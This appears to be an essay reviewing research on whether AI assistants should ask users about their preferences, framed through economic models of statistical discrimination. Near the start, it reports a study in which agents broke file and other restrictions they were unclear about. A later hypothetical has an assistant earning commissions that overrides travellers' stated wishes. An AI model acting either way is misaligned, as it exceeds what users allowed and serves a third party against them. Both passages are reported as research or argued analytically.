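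Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in newer agents. For *AM-Bench*, they removed or blurred parts of the instructions for 48 computer tasks, then ran the tasks with five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4. When the goal was unclear, agents often failed to finish. When a restriction was unclear, such as which files were off limits, they finished almost as often as with full instructions, but the share of runs that obeyed all the restrictions fell by 73 percentage points.

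Nobody replied to the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate the effect of replies, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent had asked something and substituted the average result for the same task with full instructions. By this estimate, replies would have let agents complete much of the unfinished work, but most of the broken restrictions would still have been broken. This is probably because an agent gets stuck without a goal but can carry on without knowing about a restriction. An unstated taste is more like an unknown restriction, since a model can write a complete itinerary without knowing that the traveller dislikes cities.

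Developers can train models to ask more questions. A model trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of the vague instructions in a public test set. Across vague and complete instructions, it chose correctly between asking and answering 83.95% of the time. Prompting alone may not be enough. In Li, Wu and Meng's experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), models that had only been prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

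### The right question and the right options

An agent that asks many questions doesn't necessarily ask the useful ones. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes agents that turn a user's question into a database query. With a limit of two questions, agents mostly asked about details the researchers knew were unclear. With a limit of ten, they asked an average of 4.8 such questions, 2.9 that made no important difference, and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, because irrelevant answers cancelled out the benefit of useful ones.

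Models sometimes ask too many questions and sometimes too few. In *LHAW*, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%. Across all models, they asked too little in 26% of trials, and in 48% of those where the task failed.

In these experiments, a question counts as useful if it recovers a detail the researchers had in mind. The results don't show whether models' questions cover features that matter to only a few people. A question about museums or restaurants may suit most travellers, but someone in a wheelchair may care far more about stairs.

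The options in a question can also leave people out. Suppose that 50% of travellers want sights, 30% want food, 15% want walking and 5% want to visit relatives. A question that offers only sights or food leaves out 20% of them. If someone who wants walking picks food because it appeals to them more than sights, the model has misleading evidence about them. A box for other answers would help only the people who bother to type in it.

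Nobody seems to have measured how often the options in a model's question include what the user wants. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) defines a related measure, the share of requests for which a model's list of candidate products contains at least one suitable product. Researchers could adapt it to calculate the share of questions whose options include what the user wants, separately for common and uncommon preferences. Models tend to produce a narrow range of answers, which is a reason to expect the two shares to differ.

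### What users can say

People often answer when a model asks. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), users of an assistant that asked about their circumstances supplied details such as "I enjoy walking" much more often than users of an ordinary assistant. The ordinary assistant's users were more likely to change the subject or leave. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) analysed healthcare professionals' conversations with a system that searches clinical data. Of 42 exchanges in which the system asked for clarification, 40 resolved the problem, 36 in one round.

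Those professionals presumably knew what they were looking for, and the results are less encouraging for tastes. In the sweater study in *Beyond expert users*, none of the 25 participants could state a preference on all ten features without asking for examples or an explanation. When participants asked for examples, the examples led them to state a preference 85% of the time. When they asked for explanations, the figure was 75%.

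The same paper describes simulated shoppers who start with few opinions and form more only if the agent shows or explains the right things. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when it received a full list of preferences. After five turns of conversation, the shopper ended up with the right product 27.6% of the time. The size of the drop depends on how the researchers designed the shoppers, but it shows how much a test can overstate a model's ability when the simulated users can answer any question.

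Some people don't reply. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) describes an agent that messaged 12 people to help them plan and reflect on their days. Ten didn't fully answer some of its questions, and 109 of the 336 conversations ended with the agent's last message unanswered. People who have just asked for an itinerary are probably more willing to reply than people an agent contacts at lunch.

None of these studies compared people who have common tastes with people who have uncommon ones. Someone who never eats meat has probably had to explain this many times and can answer a question about it immediately. But a person may have an unusual taste without realising it, because nobody has offered them the alternative.

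### Applying the answer

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested how models handle information that arrives in pieces. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into parts. One problem gives how fast a boy makes snowballs, how fast they melt and how many he needs. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long until the boy is ready for a snowball fight and reveals at most one more fact in each later message.

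The 15 models scored 39% lower on average with the split instructions than with the originals. When the researchers put all the parts into one message as a list, scores were only about 5% lower than with the originals, so the rewording explains little of the drop. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to lower scores.

The models could still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Their best attempts were 16% worse with split instructions, and the difference between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi trace this partly to early assumptions. Models often proposed a full solution before they had the facts, filling the gaps with guesses, and kept building on it even when later messages contradicted it.

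This weakens the case for guessing first and letting users correct mistakes. In the earlier example with six features and a 10% minority, that approach gave the highest average utility, 5.8, when every minority user made a correction. If making a correction takes away 2 points but works only 60% of the time, a minority user can expect 1.6 points instead of 4. The average is still 5.6, which is higher than the 5 points everyone gets when the system asks first and applies the answers. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore keep guessing, even though minority users would get about three times as many points if the system asked.

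A model that asks before it drafts anything has no early solution to build on, so the 39% drop may overstate the problem for clarifying questions. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and the tasks had correct answers, unlike a choice of itinerary. But real users may leave out facts or give up, which the simulated users never did. Repeating the user's earlier messages helped only partly. GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks was 93.0 with the full instruction, 59.1 with the split one, and 76.6 when a final message restated everything.

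Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, assessed the decision to ask separately from what happens afterwards. They trained two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on conversations about company finances. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. After training, they correctly decided whether to ask in about 70% of cases. But even when they rightly asked, their final answers were correct only 28% of the time for one model and 18% for the other. Some of these failures occurred because the model asked the wrong question and the simulated user gave no useful reply, so the figures reflect both bad questions and misused answers.

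*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of asking about preferences. Simulated users had hidden preferences about how a model should explain the solution to a problem, such as how much jargon to use. Each of 21 models answered with no information about the user, after asking up to five rounds of questions, and with the user's full list of preferences. The researchers put the results on a scale where 0 means no better than the generic answer, given with no information, and 100 means as good as the answer given with the full list.

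The score was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task, meaning that asking produced answers that fitted the user worse than generic ones. The highest score was 40.3. One reason is that models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, despite instructions to find out what the user wanted. Another may be that they changed parts of the answer that had been fine. Accuracy on the problems also fell from 65.2% to 60.1% when models asked questions, but most of that loss occurred even when they received the full list and had nothing to ask.

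These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the experiment shows that the benefit of having perfect information about a user can be a poor predictor of the benefit of asking.

### Preferences stated earlier, and preferences that don't fit the group

A model may need to apply a user's answer throughout a conversation. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tested models on 3,000 pairs, each consisting of a preference and a later request it applied to, and found that models often failed to apply the preference in long conversations. Stating several preferences made models follow them better, even when some conflicted. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) also found that capable models followed preferences less well as conversations grew longer. They did even worse when users had only implied a preference, or when a new situation required applying it differently.

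Models can also apply a preference where it doesn't belong. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people ignored an irrelevant stored preference 86% of the time in the simplest version of the test, while models did so 6% to 38% of the time. In one example, a user's liking for lively reunions shaped a model's suggestions for a present for a cat. This weakens the case for reducing the burden of questions by saving answers for later tasks. For example, a model may suggest a hiking trip to a traveller who once chose walking but is now planning a weekend with an elderly parent.

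The harder case is a user who states a preference that is unusual for their group, like the autistic user who adds "I love parties". Nobody seems to have tested whether models follow such statements from autistic users or any other group.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) comes closest to testing whether users' answers correct the output, but it studies identity rather than preferences. Simulated users stated their gender or race, then discussed interests stereotypically associated with a different group. Stating an identity generally reduced the influence of those interests. But for some users, including those who said they were white, a probe (a tool for reading a model's internal state) still pointed to the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. The probe doesn't measure whether this affects the advice users get.

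### Catching what is still wrong

If a model fails to apply a user's answer, the user may still notice and object. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested whether being asked questions makes people less careful. Each of the 180 participants used an AI assistant for three of six tasks, such as buying a car, finding a flat or arranging a group dinner. Half answered two questions before each response, and half got the response straight away.

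Each task had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For example, a smart lock had to be in place within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves. The researchers wrote the paragraphs of every response in advance. Where the assistant had asked a question, the response followed the participant's choice, and otherwise it followed one of the two options at random. In two of the three tasks, the response broke one fixed requirement, such as by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

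| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Responses accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, and saw less need to double-check the responses. But they were hardly better at telling good responses from bad. People accepted correct responses more often than faulty ones by 22 percentage points without questions and by 24 with them.

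Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the responses fitted participants' preferences better. Requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% of tasks to 11%. Differences in taste also make the figures for faulty responses harder to interpret, since someone who rejected a faulty response may have disliked the hotel and never noticed the fault. Participants pointed out the fault in 38% of faulty responses when the AI asked no questions and 30% when it did, a difference that could be due to chance.

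Participants who answered questions accepted 60% of responses with a fault in a part they had been asked about, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. They pointed out the fault in 23% of cases when it was in a part they had been asked about, and in 37% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once people have discussed a part of the task and seen their choice reflected in the response, they treat it as settled. The choice itself may also have made the paragraph more appealing, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

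By design, the assistant in the experiment honoured every preference it asked about, so the experiment can't show whether real models apply users' answers, or whether people would notice if a model ignored them. It also didn't compare social groups, or people with common and uncommon tastes. People were more satisfied even though the responses broke just as many requirements, so satisfaction is weak evidence that asking has worked.

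Asking can reduce the number of people who end up with a wrong plan even if it makes them check less carefully. Suppose people accept 39% of wrong plans when the model hasn't asked them anything and 52% when it has, and anyone who objects gets the right plan. Asking then helps as long as it prevents more than a quarter of the wrong drafts. In the example at the start of this section, asking cuts the number of walkers who get a wrong draft from 20 to 8, so the number who end up with the wrong trip falls from about 8 to about 4.

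### When a model understands some users less well

In the labour market, a noisier test makes an employer rely more on the group average. The same could happen when a model asks users what they want, if it misreads answers in some dialects or languages more often. Suppose 20 of 200 users in each of two groups want something other than the default, and the model reads 95% of answers correctly in one group and 85% in the other.

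| | Wrong results among 20 minority users | Wrong results among 180 majority users |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 20 | 0 |
| 95% of answers read correctly | 1 | 9 |
| 85%, and the model allows for its errors | 20 | 0 |
| 85%, and the model takes every answer at face value | 3 | 27 |

When a minority makes up 10% of users, an answer has to be more than 90% accurate to outweigh the default. Below that accuracy, a model that accounted for its own error rate would ignore the minority's answers. If it followed them anyway, it would help the minority but make more mistakes overall than if it had never asked.

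Good evidence shows that models handle some dialects less well. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and rewrote them in other dialects. For Singaporean and African American English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on a set of yes-or-no questions and by 7 to 20 points on a set of exam questions. Starting from correct answers exaggerates the drop, because any rewording would turn some lucky guesses into mistakes. But average accuracy was also lower when the researchers counted all the questions.

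In *EnDive* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on a logic test fell from 83.75% to 78.95% when the questions were in African American English. But accuracy does not always fall when the questions are in a dialect. GPT-4o-mini solved 92.07% of a set of maths problems in Indian English and 88.94% in standard English.

*DialectLLM* (2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to identify English dialects, and argues that a model can't reliably understand users if it can't tell whether they are speaking, say, Canadian or Nigerian English. That doesn't follow, since people often understand a speaker whose accent they can't place. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) had three versions of Gemini and GPT models continue transcripts of real conversations. The models used fewer features of the dialect than the human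 speakers did. This concerns how models write, and a model could understand a dialect that it seldom imitates.

Models may find answers to clarifying questions easier to understand than the questions in these tests. "Walking" is the same word in many dialects, and a user who clicks on an option doesn't have to write anything. Asking could then be more helpful for users whom the model understands less well than for others. In the earlier example with a preference variance of 100, hints with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 gave the two groups average squared errors of 20 and 50. If a simple question raises the reliability to 0.95 for both groups, both errors fall to 5, and the gap disappears.

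If the model instead started with no hints and asked an open question, and the answers had reliabilities of 0.8 in one group and 0.5 in the other, the errors would fall from 100 in both groups to 20 and 50. Both groups would be better off, but asking would create a gap between them. No study seems to have measured how accurately models interpret answers to their own questions when those answers are in different dialects, so it is unclear which case is more realistic.

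### The missing experiment

No study appears to have measured the gap between majority and minority users before and after a model asks them what they want. Park and colleagues calculated such a gap theoretically. Li, Bose and colleagues compared answers with and without questions but reported averages over simulated users. Zheng and colleagues studied real people but fixed the responses in advance.

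Asking users what they want can lower the overall error rate while widening the gap between groups. Suppose that asking reduces wrong results from 20% to 10% among majority users but leaves them at 80% among the 10% of users in a minority. The overall error rate falls from 26% to 17%, but the gap grows from 60 percentage points to 70.

To measure the gap, researchers could recruit people who are planning a real trip. Some weeks beforehand, each person would choose between pairs of finished itineraries that differ in one feature, such as pace or the amount of walking. These choices would show what people want even if they can't put it into words, and how common each preference is. The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of four versions of the same model:

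- one that writes the itinerary straight away;
- one that asks its own questions first;
- one that receives the preferences from the earlier choices;
- one that asks questions but ignores the answers.

The main result would be the share of features the itinerary gets wrong, counted separately for common and uncommon preferences. Comparing the first two versions would show whether asking narrows the gap, and the third would show how far it could narrow if the model had complete information. The fourth would separate the effect of the information from the effect of being asked, which Zheng and colleagues could not do. Participants in that version would need an explanation and a proper itinerary afterwards.

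The researchers should keep the full conversations to see whether the model failed to ask, left out an option or ignored the answer. They should also record how long people spend answering questions and correcting the plan, and ask them after the trip whether they were happy with it. Including speakers of several dialects would test whether asking helps some groups less. Some participants could mention their group as well as an unusual preference, to test whether the group still affects the plan.

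The experiment would need far more people with uncommon preferences than an ordinary sample provides. Zheng and colleagues had 90 people in each condition. A 10% minority would be only nine of them, and an estimate of their error rate could be off by about 33 percentage points either way. Researchers could use the earlier choices between itineraries to recruit equal numbers of majority and minority users. With 45 of each in every condition, the margin would be about 15 points, so the experiment could detect a large change in the gap but not a small one.

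## Where the comparison with employers breaks down

Such an experiment is needed partly because users differ from job applicants in ways that Phelps's model leaves out. Some of these differences make asking a user more effective than testing an applicant, and others make it less effective.

### Who gains from a false answer

Applicants gain by appearing more skilled than they are. Suppose that skill and noise both have a variance of 100, so λ is 0.5, and that half the applicants at every level of skill cheat to add 20 points to their scores. An employer who knows this but can't tell who cheated subtracts 10 points from every score. The predictions are then right on average, but the employer still overrates the cheats and underrates the honest applicants. The cheating also adds 100 to the variance of the noise, which lowers λ to 0.33 and gives the group mean more weight.

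A user who gives a false answer usually gets a worse plan. For example, someone who prefers walking but claims to love museums will get a week of museum visits. Users therefore have less reason than job applicants to misrepresent themselves, so their answers should be more reliable, which favours asking.

Users do have one reason to exaggerate. A model that uses Phelps's formula pulls every answer towards the average. With λ at 0.5 and an average pace of 50, a user who asks for a pace of 70 gets about 60, and would have to ask for 90 to get 70. Exaggerating does no harm if the model corrects for it. If all users doubled their distance from the average and the model corrected for that, the noise would be smaller relative to the differences between users, and the average squared error would fall from 50 to 20. Employers can't agree on a correction like this with applicants, because every applicant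 wants the highest prediction they can get.

Honesty doesn't help users who have yet to decide what they want. Suppose that 30% of the walkers and 30% of the sightseers in the China example haven't decided and pick whichever option comes first. If the question lists sights first, 6 of the 20 walkers choose sights by mistake, and no sightseer makes a mistake. If it lists walking first, all 20 walkers choose walking, but so do 24 sightseers. Only 45% of the people who choose walking then want it, so a model that accounted for this would ignore the answer and send everyone to Beijing. An applicant has a level of skill before taking an employer's test, but some users may have no preference until they see the options, so the question partly creates their answer.

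Other users know what they want but would rather not say. Suppose that 20 of 100 users want a meatless menu, and half of them refuse to answer because their reason is religious or medical. Of the other 80, 8 refuse because they find the question nosy. A model that infers nothing from a refusal serves meat to 10 people who don't want it. A model that updates correctly gives all 18 who refused a meatless menu, since 10 of them want one, but it then acts on what some of them were trying to keep private. Employers face a similar choice when an applicant leaves a question blank. But an employer may want the private fact itself, while someone planning a menu only needs to know which dishes to avoid. Asking about the dishes and not the reason reveals less, although a request to leave out pork may still suggest a religion.

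Users can also lose by being honest if the assistant serves a seller as well. Suppose an assistant earns a commission on hotel bookings and asks a traveller for the most they would pay. A traveller who would pay $200, but would be happy with a room at $120, does better to say $130. Like a job applicant, this traveller has an incentive to misreport, which makes the answer less reliable.

A commission can also change what the model does with an honest answer. If the right plan is worth 1, the wrong plan is worth nothing, and a sightseeing booking earns the seller an extra 0.5, then a walking trip is worth p and a sightseeing trip is worth 1 − p + 0.5, where p is the chance that the user is a walker. The model therefore plans a walking trip only if p is above 75%. In the China example, hiking boots raised p to 60%, which is no longer enough to change the plan, while the answer "walking" raised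 it to 83%, which is still enough. If the commission is worth 0.7, the threshold rises to 85%, and the model plans a Beijing trip even for walkers who answered "walking".

### Mistakes that someone can correct

An applicant whom an employer wrongly rejects can seldom get the decision reversed, and the employer may never learn of the mistake. But a user who gets an itinerary based on a wrong guess can read it and object, so a wrong guess does less harm in a chat, and asking beforehand matters less.

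This advantage shrinks when the model acts on the user's behalf. If an agent has already bought non-refundable flights to Beijing, the traveller is not much better off than the rejected applicant. Users also can't object if they don't know that the plan left something out, such as a walking route.

From corrections, a developer learns only the tastes of users who object. At the acceptance rate in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, about 8 of the 20 walkers would accept the sightseeing plan and look like satisfied sightseers. A developer who trusted the record would conclude that 12% of users are walkers, when the share is actually 20%.

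### Information without losers

Every employer prefers more skill to less, but users' preferences can't be ranked this way. A walking trip, for example, is no better or worse than a sightseeing trip. In Castro and colleagues' model, each preference stands for an equally good way of doing the task, and they differ only in how common they are.

Asking can therefore help some users without hurting others. In Phelps's model, a better test lowers the pay of people below their group's average, and when jobs are limited, even a perfect test only changes who gets them. But an AI model that asks can give all 100 users the right dinner. The only reasons a user might have to prefer the average person's dinner to their own are the bother of answering and the loss of privacy.

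Ranking comes back if the model does some tasks better than others. It was trained on far more writing about Beijing than about Guizhou, so it may plan a better week of sights than of country walks. Suppose a sightseeing plan scores 90 out of 100 with people who want one, and a walking plan scores 70 with people who want that. Asking users which they want helps the walkers a great deal, but their plan still scores 20 points lower, and more questions can't close that gap.

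### Beliefs that create the difference they assume

In all the examples so far, the guess has not changed the person. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that research on fair algorithms typically takes people's traits as given, as Phelps did. In Arrow's theory, by contrast, employers' expectations affect how much skill workers acquire.

In Arrow's model, as Fang and Moro describe it, a firm pays to test each worker it considers for a skilled job, and competition forces it to pass any profit on in wages. Suppose a skilled worker produces 100 and each test costs 10. If half of a group is skilled, the firm tests two people for every skilled worker it finds, so it can pay 80. If only a fifth is skilled, it tests five and can pay only 50. An unskilled job pays 40, so training raises a worker's pay by 40 in the first case and by 10 in the second. Suppose also that,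 in every group, half the workers can train at a cost below 40 and a fifth at a cost below 10. Whether the firm expects half or a fifth of a group to be skilled, that share will train, so two identical groups can end up with different wages.

Fang and Moro point out a flaw in Arrow's model. Workers who fail the test earn nothing, so no unskilled worker should agree to take it. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury made Arrow's argument more precise in 1993. In their model, wages are fixed, and the firm sees a noisy test result and chooses who gets the better job.

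For example, suppose 40% of trained workers clearly pass the test and the other 60% get an unclear result, while 80% of untrained workers clearly fail and the other 20% get an unclear result. The better job pays 100 more than the ordinary one. The firm gains as much by giving the better job to a trained worker as it loses by giving it to an untrained one.

| | Firm expects 60% of the group to be trained | Firm expects 20% of the group to be trained |
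|---|---|---|
| Unclear results among 100 workers | 36 trained, 8 untrained | 12 trained, 16 untrained |
| What the firm does with them | Gives them the better job | Refuses them |
| Chance of the better job with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of the better job without training | 20% | 0% |
| Average gain from training | 80 | 40 |

If 60% of workers in both groups can train for less than 80, and 20% for less than 40, both expectations come true. Workers in the second group can't change the firm's mind by training individually, because it judges their unclear results by the whole group's record. Fang and Moro call this a coordination failure. If more of the second group trained, that group and the firm would be better off, and the first group would lose nothing.

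Better information has a larger effect here than in Phelps's model. With a perfect test, training is worth 100 to everyone, the same share of each group trains, and the difference in average skill disappears.

The model by Lundberg and Startz works differently, because the groups must start with tests of unequal reliability. Members of the group with the noisier test study less, as the formula shows:

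study = (b / c) × λ

Here b is the skill each unit of study adds, and c is how fast the burden of studying grows with each further unit. If b is 10 and c is 5, study adds 16 points of skill when λ is 0.8 and 10 points when it is 0.5, so average pay differs by 6 points between groups with the same natural ability. A more reliable test for the second group would close this gap too.

Users likewise have little reason to describe their tastes if an extra sentence hardly changes the output. Their tastes stay the same, but the model has less evidence of them and keeps using the default.

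### Whether defaults change what people want

A default could also change tastes directly. Suppose a quarter of the walkers who get a sightseeing trip come to prefer sights. After three trips, the number of walkers falls from 20 in 100 to about 8. If the developer updates the model's prior after each trip, the prior is accurate every time, so a check of premise 2 would find nothing wrong. This resembles Arrow's theory, except that the traveller changes through habit rather than in response to a wage. Habit could also work the other way, if people tire of famous sights.

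Castro and colleagues assume that tastes are fixed, but they cite two 2023 experiments on writing with AI. Bhat and colleagues found that people may use an AI's suggestions even when they disagree with them overall, which shows an effect on the text. Jakesch and colleagues found that a biased model could also change writers' own views. Their result is better evidence for an effect like Arrow's, although an opinion may be easier to change than a taste for walking.

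The 2026 study of Japanese and American emails shows that AI drafts changed people's emails, but not whether the drafts changed how people would write without them, because nobody wrote another unaided email after using them.

If defaults do change users' tastes, asking users what they want works less well than a better test of workers does in Coate and Loury's model. A better test gives workers a reason to train, while asking only reveals tastes that earlier defaults have already shaped. Asking would help most if the AI did it early, or if the options it offered reminded people of things they had stopped considering.

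### Models trained on their own users' output

An AI model's estimate of users' tastes can change even if the tastes themselves don't. Castro and colleagues analyse a loop in which developers train each new AI model on what people produced with the previous one. In the itinerary example from their one-period model, about 61% of users accepted the default pace of 50, although few wanted exactly that, so the next AI model would learn that most people want 50.

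A narrower prior makes every description less effective, as in the earlier example of a model that underestimates how much people differ. Suppose a user who wants a pace of 70 sends a description whose noise has a variance of 25. If the model's assumed variance for preferences falls from 100 to 4, the description moves the plan less than 3 points from the average instead of 16. Users must then write more to get the same result. Some settle for the default, which narrows the next prior further.

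Castro and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the people with the most unusual tastes. Their main results assume that everyone uses the AI and that tastes are spread symmetrically around the average:

| Spread of tastes | What happens to the outputs |
|---|---|
| No taste lies beyond some distance from the average | They all become identical after a finite number of rounds |
| Tastes have no limit, but their variance is finite | They never become identical in a finite number of rounds, but their variance may shrink towards zero |
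| Very unusual tastes are common enough to make the variance infinite | Their variance stays infinite |

If tastes have a limit, so does the gain from describing them. A user who wants 70 can reduce the squared error by at most 400. Once the prior is narrow enough, writing a description that changes the plan takes more effort than the gain is worth, and even the users with the most unusual tastes give up. If tastes have no limit, somebody always has enough to gain. For a bell curve, Castro and colleagues believe that variety still vanishes eventually, but they have not proved it. Many real tastes have limits (nobody wants to visit 50 temples a day), so the first row may be the most realistic.

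Variety survives if people can do the task without AI. As the model's output narrows, people with unusual tastes stop using it and work alone. Their work enters the training data, the next model serves them better, and they return. Variety therefore falls and recovers in cycles, but never drops below a fixed level. This protection weakens if people forget how to do the task themselves.

Developers can also add work that people produced without AI. In simulations where tastes had a variance of 1, adding work from the 1% of people with the most unusual tastes kept the variance of outputs at 0.57. Adding work from the half of the population closest to the average kept it at only 0.05, because that work mostly repeated the default.

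Making it easier for users to say what they want can restore variety completely, but only if it happens before every output has become identical. After that, the model treats one guess about what everyone wants as certain, so nothing users say changes the output. A developer who postpones better questions may therefore introduce them too late to have any effect.

The loop is a worst case, because each model learns only from the previous model's users. Castro and colleagues cite research in which models stayed varied when developers kept the original human data and added AI text to it. That research dealt with errors that build up in training, whereas the loop Castro and colleagues describe arises even with a perfect AI.

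### Whether competition corrects mistakes

Aigner and Cain expected employers who misjudge workers to lose money to those who judge them correctly. Onuchic describes Arrow's similar objection to Becker's theory, that employers without prejudice should make more profit and eventually take over the market.

Competition should also put some pressure on developers to correct inaccurate beliefs about users. If 60% of travellers want free afternoons and one model plans as if hardly any do, a rival can win most of its users. But competition may reward a default that accurately reflects the majority's preference, because most users want it.

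Suppose several models all plan sightseeing trips by default and share the users equally. A developer that switched its default to walking would attract every walker, or 20% of all users, and lose every sightseer. It would gain users overall only if its current share were below 20%, which requires more than five models. With three or four, no developer would gain by switching, so walkers would have no better option. A model that asked could serve both groups, but some sightseers might prefer a rival that planned their trip without asking.

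Switching is also harder than this example assumes. Onuchic describes a model by Dan Black in which workers must spend time searching for jobs. If some employers refuse to hire Black workers, those workers expect less from further searching and accept lower wages, so even unprejudiced employers can offer them less. Similarly, if most chatbots serve a minority badly, another developer can keep those users without serving them well. Jiang and colleagues found that different models give similar answers, which suggests that users may gain little by looking elsewhere.

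What a decision-maker learns also depends on which results it sees. In another model that Onuchic describes, an employer learns about workers from either their successes or their failures. If it sees only failures, a favoured worker who hasn't failed looks better every month and keeps getting the work, while others never get a chance. If it sees only successes, a favoured worker looks worse with each month without one, until the employer tries somebody else. A developer who relies on complaints is like the employer who sees only failures, because a default that few people complain about keeps looking better. Asking users avoids this problem, since the AI can learn that someone likes walking without first planning them a walk.

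### Biases learned from experience

A language model can also develop a bias of its own. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player hires for a fictional city with four invented groups, including the Tufa and the Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the player fills one job by choosing among four applicants, one from each group, and learns at once whether the person hired did well. The player isn't told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

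Many players still sorted the groups into different kinds of work, such as doctors' jobs for one group and janitors' jobs for another. Wu and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where each group gets an equal mix of four types of job, to 2, where each group gets only one type. Random hiring scored 0.25 rather than 0 because chance produces some unevenness over 40 rounds. People scored 0.84, and the most advanced models in the study averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83.

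The pattern usually varied from one game to the next, so it probably came from early successes within each game and not from stereotypes in the training text. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than older ones did, even though they did better on a standard test of social bias. Telling the models to value diversity reduced the sorting most, while raising the temperature generally made no significant difference.

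Competition would not correct this bias. An employer that gives all the doctors' jobs to the Tufa can expect 36 successes in 40 rounds, as many as one that hires at random. After a few successes, a player who cares only about the score has little reason to try anyone else.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and they were hiring people, not guessing what users want. An ordinary chat also gives a model no record of how its guesses turned out for other users. But an assistant that keeps such a record could form the same kind of rule after a few guesses happen to be right, for instance that people with a certain name like museums. Asking should then help more than it could in the game, because each user can supply evidence that the rule is wrong.

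### Whether an accurate guess can wrong someone

Suppose a model infers from a user's name that they belong to group B in the menu example, and leaves out the meat because 60% of B want a meatless menu. The guess is well founded, but a user who eats meat still gets the wrong dinner, and may also complain that the model didn't treat them as an individual.

American law recognises a version of this complaint. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, writes that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to accept generalisations about groups as a justification for otherwise illegal discrimination. But practices that violate this principle are common. Some medical algorithms, for example, make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with the same symptoms.

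The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that generalising from sound statistics is wrong. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad*, he asks who would not rather take investment advice from a retired judge than from a former used-car salesman. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) describes another of his arguments, that decisions which seem to consider the individual are still generalisations. A test score predicts an applicant's skill only because of how other people with that score have performed. Likewise, a user who answers "walking" gets what other people who gave that answer have liked. On this view, asking improves the guess by replacing a broad category with a narrower one, but the guess is still a generalisation.

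The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also accepts group statistics as evidence. As Beeghly (2018) explains in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, he holds that we treat people as individuals when we use all the relevant information that is reasonably available. Whether information is reasonably available depends on how hard it is to get. An employer may need an interview or a test, while a model can often get it by asking one question. The standard is therefore stricter for the model than for the employer, and it applies both when the model guesses from a user's name and when it defaults to what most users want.

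In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Benjamin Eidelson gives a different reason for the complaint. He argues that people are individuals in a morally important sense because they shape their own lives, so anyone who judges them should give reasonable weight to evidence of their choices. Ignoring that evidence is like judging a work of art without considering what the artist did with the materials. Eidelson's account can explain why a name and a mention of hiking boots seem different even though Bayes' rule treats them alike, since the traveller chose the boots.

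Eidelson thinks inferences from race are disrespectful when they displace evidence of a person's choices, but that respect can also require attention to race, for example when bias has distorted a student's school record. By the same reasoning, a model may need the information that a user is autistic to interpret the user's request correctly.

Both accounts have critics. Beeghly describes a man raised in an isolated sect who sees gay protesters and thinks of them as degenerates. He may be using all the information available to him, yet he wrongs them. Beeghly concludes that not every wrongful stereotype is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, add that Lippert-Rasmussen's standard doesn't distinguish failing to treat people as individuals from ordinary carelessness with evidence. Against Eidelson,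 they argue that locking people up violates their autonomy but doesn't necessarily ignore their individuality. They propose that we fail to treat people as individuals when we judge them by a social category without evidence of their own beliefs, desires or intentions. A guess about dinner based only on a name seems to fit that description, even if the statistics are accurate.

So these writers would probably disagree about a user who has said nothing about food. They have much less to disagree about if the user has answered "I eat meat" and the model still suggests the group's usual dinner. Even Schauer could object to that, because the answer is far better evidence than the user's name.
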